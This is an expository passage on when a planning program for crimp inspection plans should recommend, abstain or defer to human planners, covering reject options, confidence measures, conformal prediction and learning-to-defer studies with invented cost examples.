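Accuracy treats every wrong plan alike, but a plan that inspects too much wastes time and one that inspects too little lets defects escape. Suppose nine out of ten of the planner's mistakes are plans that inspect too much, while eight out of ten of the program's inspect too little. This could happen if the library contains light plans that only looked successful. Ranking scenarios by hand takes an hour and costs €60, and checking a recommendation costs €10. A plan that inspects too much costs €500. One that inspects too little costs €1,000 for an ordinary part and €50,000 for a part whose failure could injure someone. With the earlier values and b = 0.6, these invented costs give:

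| | Planner alone | Planner with recommendation | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that inspect too much | 18% | 2.7% | 2% |
| Plans that inspect too little | 2% | 5.0% | 8% |
| Planner's time per decision | €60 | €15 | €0 |
| Average cost, ordinary part | €170 | €78 | €90 |
| Average cost, safety-critical part | €1,150 | €2,514 | €4,010 |

The plant should show the recommendation for the ordinary part and let the planner decide without it for the safety-critical part. Without the recommendation, the planner is wrong in 20% of cases instead of 7.7%, but those mistakes are mostly harmless. The best choice changes when a plan that inspects too little costs about €4,100.

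For the safety-critical part, measuring every piece would cost even less, if measuring is enough to catch the faults, because it wastes at most €500. A fixed rule can therefore do better than both the planner and the program when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

### When the program should give no advice

A plant can have the program show a recommendation only when the recommendation is likely to be right. Machine learning researchers call this a reject option. Chow worked out the best rule for it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) write in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the program should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

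If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for no answer, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only has to determine whether this probability is above 80%, not its exact value.

For control plans, the cost of not answering includes the planner's mistakes as well as the planner's time. In the table above, handing an ordinary part to the planner costs €170. If the plant used recommendations unchecked, a wrong recommendation to sample would cost €1,000, so the program should recommend sampling only if the chance of error is below 17%. A wrong recommendation to measure every part would cost €500, so the limit would be 34%. For the safety-critical part, the limit for sampling is 2.3%. A recommendation to measure every part needs no limit, because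 even a wrong one costs less than the €1,150 for handing the part over.

These separate limits resemble the rules in the sampling standards, which tighten inspection automatically but require consent to reduce it below normal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) gives another reason to use separate limits. Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each possible answer does better.

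Raising the required probability makes the remaining recommendations more accurate but leaves planners with more work. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "coverage" for the share of cases that get an answer. A program with 99% accuracy but 2% coverage would be of little use to a planner with thirty features to work through.

A plant that can't estimate the cost of handing a case to a person could instead set a target, such as at most 5% wrong recommendations or recommendations for at least 60% of cases. Franc and colleagues proved that using a cost, an error limit or a minimum share of cases leads to the same kind of strategy, which is to estimate the risk of error for each case and make a recommendation only when that risk is below a threshold.

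### Setting the similarity threshold

The 2020 system leaves the similarity threshold to the planner, but a plant could choose one with the earlier test that hides each stored case in turn. It would sort the matches and mismatches by the distance to the nearest remaining case. Here is an invented result for a library of 40 cases:

| Distance to nearest case | Hidden cases | Same scenario | Share |
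|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Over 0.40 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

With a threshold of 0.20, the program makes a recommendation for 28 of the 40 cases and is right in 24 (86%). With a threshold of 0.40, it makes 36 recommendations and is right in 27 (75%). Both figures are above the 72% that recommendations need with b = 0.6, but only three of the eight recommendations that the higher threshold adds are right. The planner would do better alone on those eight cases, so the threshold should stay at 0.20. The plant has to check the accuracy of the added recommendations separately, because accurate recommendations at short distances can keep the overall figure high even when those at longer distances are often wrong.

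This assumes the planner is equally accurate at every distance, but the planner may be less accurate at large distances. A crimp with no close match in the library may be unfamiliar to the planner too, just as new moulds puzzled Lockheed's expert operators.

The test can also overstate how well the program would do on a new press. If the library contains three updates of the plan for one press, hiding one leaves two near copies for the program to find. Hiding all the cases from the same press at once avoids this. The plant should also count a match as correct only if its records of escaped defects show that the scenario worked.

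### Close matches that mislead

Hendrickx and colleagues describe two problems, novelty and ambiguity. A distance threshold protects only against novelty, where the new case is unlike anything in the library. In ambiguity, similar cases have different answers, so the nearest case can be very close and still have the wrong answer.

When General Electric used past cases to diagnose broken machines from their error logs, it found that matches could be ambiguous. Cuddihy and Cheetham's *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match* (1998), a patent assigned to the company, describes a new case that is closest to an old case with solution z, but cases with solution y surround them both, so y is more likely to work. The patent therefore gives each stored case its own function for converting similarity into confidence, based on whether similar cases had the same solution.

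Cheetham (2000), in *Case-Based Reasoning with Confidence*, proposed calculating a confidence value so that users know whether to use a result. Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019), in *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, explain the method. Developers list possible signs of a reliable answer, such as how many of the nearest cases share the best solution and how similar those cases are to the new one. The average similarity of cases that suggest a different solution can be a warning sign. The developers then use a decision tree to find which signs best predicted whether past answers were correct.

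The program then runs the hidden-case test and compares the error with each sign. A fitted curve converts each sign into an expected error, and a scale converts that error into confidence. On the scale that Gates and colleagues use, an error below 5% is "good" and gives a confidence of at least 0.75, while an error above 10% is "poor" and gives less than 0.5. Finally, the program averages the values from the different signs.

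A control scenario is either right or wrong, so a plant would measure the share of hidden cases the program got right instead of the size of the error. For example, the program might be right 90% of the time when all five nearest cases agree and 55% of the time when they split three to two. It could then recommend a scenario when the cases agree and show the planner the conflicting cases when they split, even if the nearest case is equally close in both situations.

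A newer technique, conformal prediction, offers a guaranteed error rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies it to choices between two answers. For a crimp, the program would compare sampling and full measurement separately with past cases and discard any option that looks too unusual. It would recommend an option only if exactly one remained. If both remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is novel.

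An overall error rate of 5% can mean that 10% of recommendations are wrong. The overall rate includes cases where both scenarios remain, which can't count as errors. If both remain in half of all cases and exactly one remains in the other half, all the errors fall on the recommendations, doubling their error rate. In its basic form, the method can't discard any scenario at an error rate of 1% if a program has only 40 past cases, because even a new case stranger than all of them ranks as 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, which may stop being true when a new terminal supplier starts.

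### Training a program to pass cases to people

The reject option depends only on how likely the program is to be wrong. Suppose the program has a 70% chance of being right about a crimp and the planner has a 60% chance. If the program must be at least 80% likely to be right to keep a case, the crimp would go to the planner, who is more likely to get it wrong. Learning to defer trains a model to predict whether the program or the planner will do better on a case and to assign the case accordingly.

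*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues, who presented it in 2018 as a way to make people and AI jointly more accurate and fair. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then showed how to train the part that predicts together with the part that hands cases over to people.

Researchers have mostly tested the method on simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays by real radiologists working with and without AI help. For each possible condition, the model chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI's advice.

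| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI advice | 92.3% |
| Model choosing between AI and unaided radiologists | 92.0% |
| Model choosing among all three | 97.5% |

The model sent 38% of the decisions to radiologists. It did just as well when given only the condition in question as when also given features of the X-ray. A model given only the condition has to treat every question about that condition the same way, so it amounts to a short list of who should decide on which conditions. A plant might similarly find that planners do better on split terminals and the program does better on drifting crimp heights, and could write that down as a rule without training a model.

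Sun and colleagues based the 97.5% on the readings of several radiologists pooled into one, whereas a control plan often depends on one planner's judgement. No radiologist worked with the finished system, so the result also relies on the assumption that people judge a case the same way however it reaches them.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption can fail. They asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies, all passed on to them by a model, as smooth or not smooth. When most of the pictures were of one type, people made more mistakes on that type than when the mix was more even. They may have expected a mixture and begun to doubt their correct answers after a long run of the same one.

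Lopsided mixtures are likely because models tend to pass on the kinds of cases they have seen least. Pesenti and colleagues had three methods pass on about 10% of all cases in a set of chest X-rays, including 38% to 48% of the cases of a rare lung condition. A planning program might mostly pass on crimps that need full measurement. After choosing full measurement twelve times in a row, a planner might then choose sampling because it seems due. Telling planners what mixture to expect could help prevent this.

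### Few cases and late results

The main obstacle for a plant is a lack of data. Sun and colleagues had 324 images and 14 conditions, or about 4,500 decisions with known answers. When the model with only two choices failed to beat the AI alone, they still blamed the modest size of the dataset. A plant may have only 40 stored plans and may not learn until months later which of them let bad crimps through.

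Even the simple threshold test is uncertain with so few cases. In the invented library, 9 of the 12 recommendations at distances between 0.10 and 0.20 were right, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. The plant would need about 70 cases in that band alone to estimate a rate of 75% to within 10 percentage points.

The program's choices also limit what the plant can learn. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that has to learn when to ask people, using feedback that arrives late and only for the cases it sent to them. If a planning program stops sending crimps with copper wire to planners, the plant no longer finds out how well planners would handle them. Sending planners a few randomly chosen cases without a recommendation would keep the estimate of h up to date, but would add some work.

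The acceptance rate for wrong advice, b, is the hardest number to estimate from normal work. With 50 recommendations a year and q = 0.9, a planner sees about five wrong ones. If the planner accepts three of them, b could be between 15% and 95%, a range that includes the break-even value of 88.75%. Practice cases that include 50 wrong recommendations would give a much better estimate. If planners accepted 30 of the 50, b would probably be between 45% and 74%, low enough to make their checks worthwhile if they were as careful in normal work as in practice.
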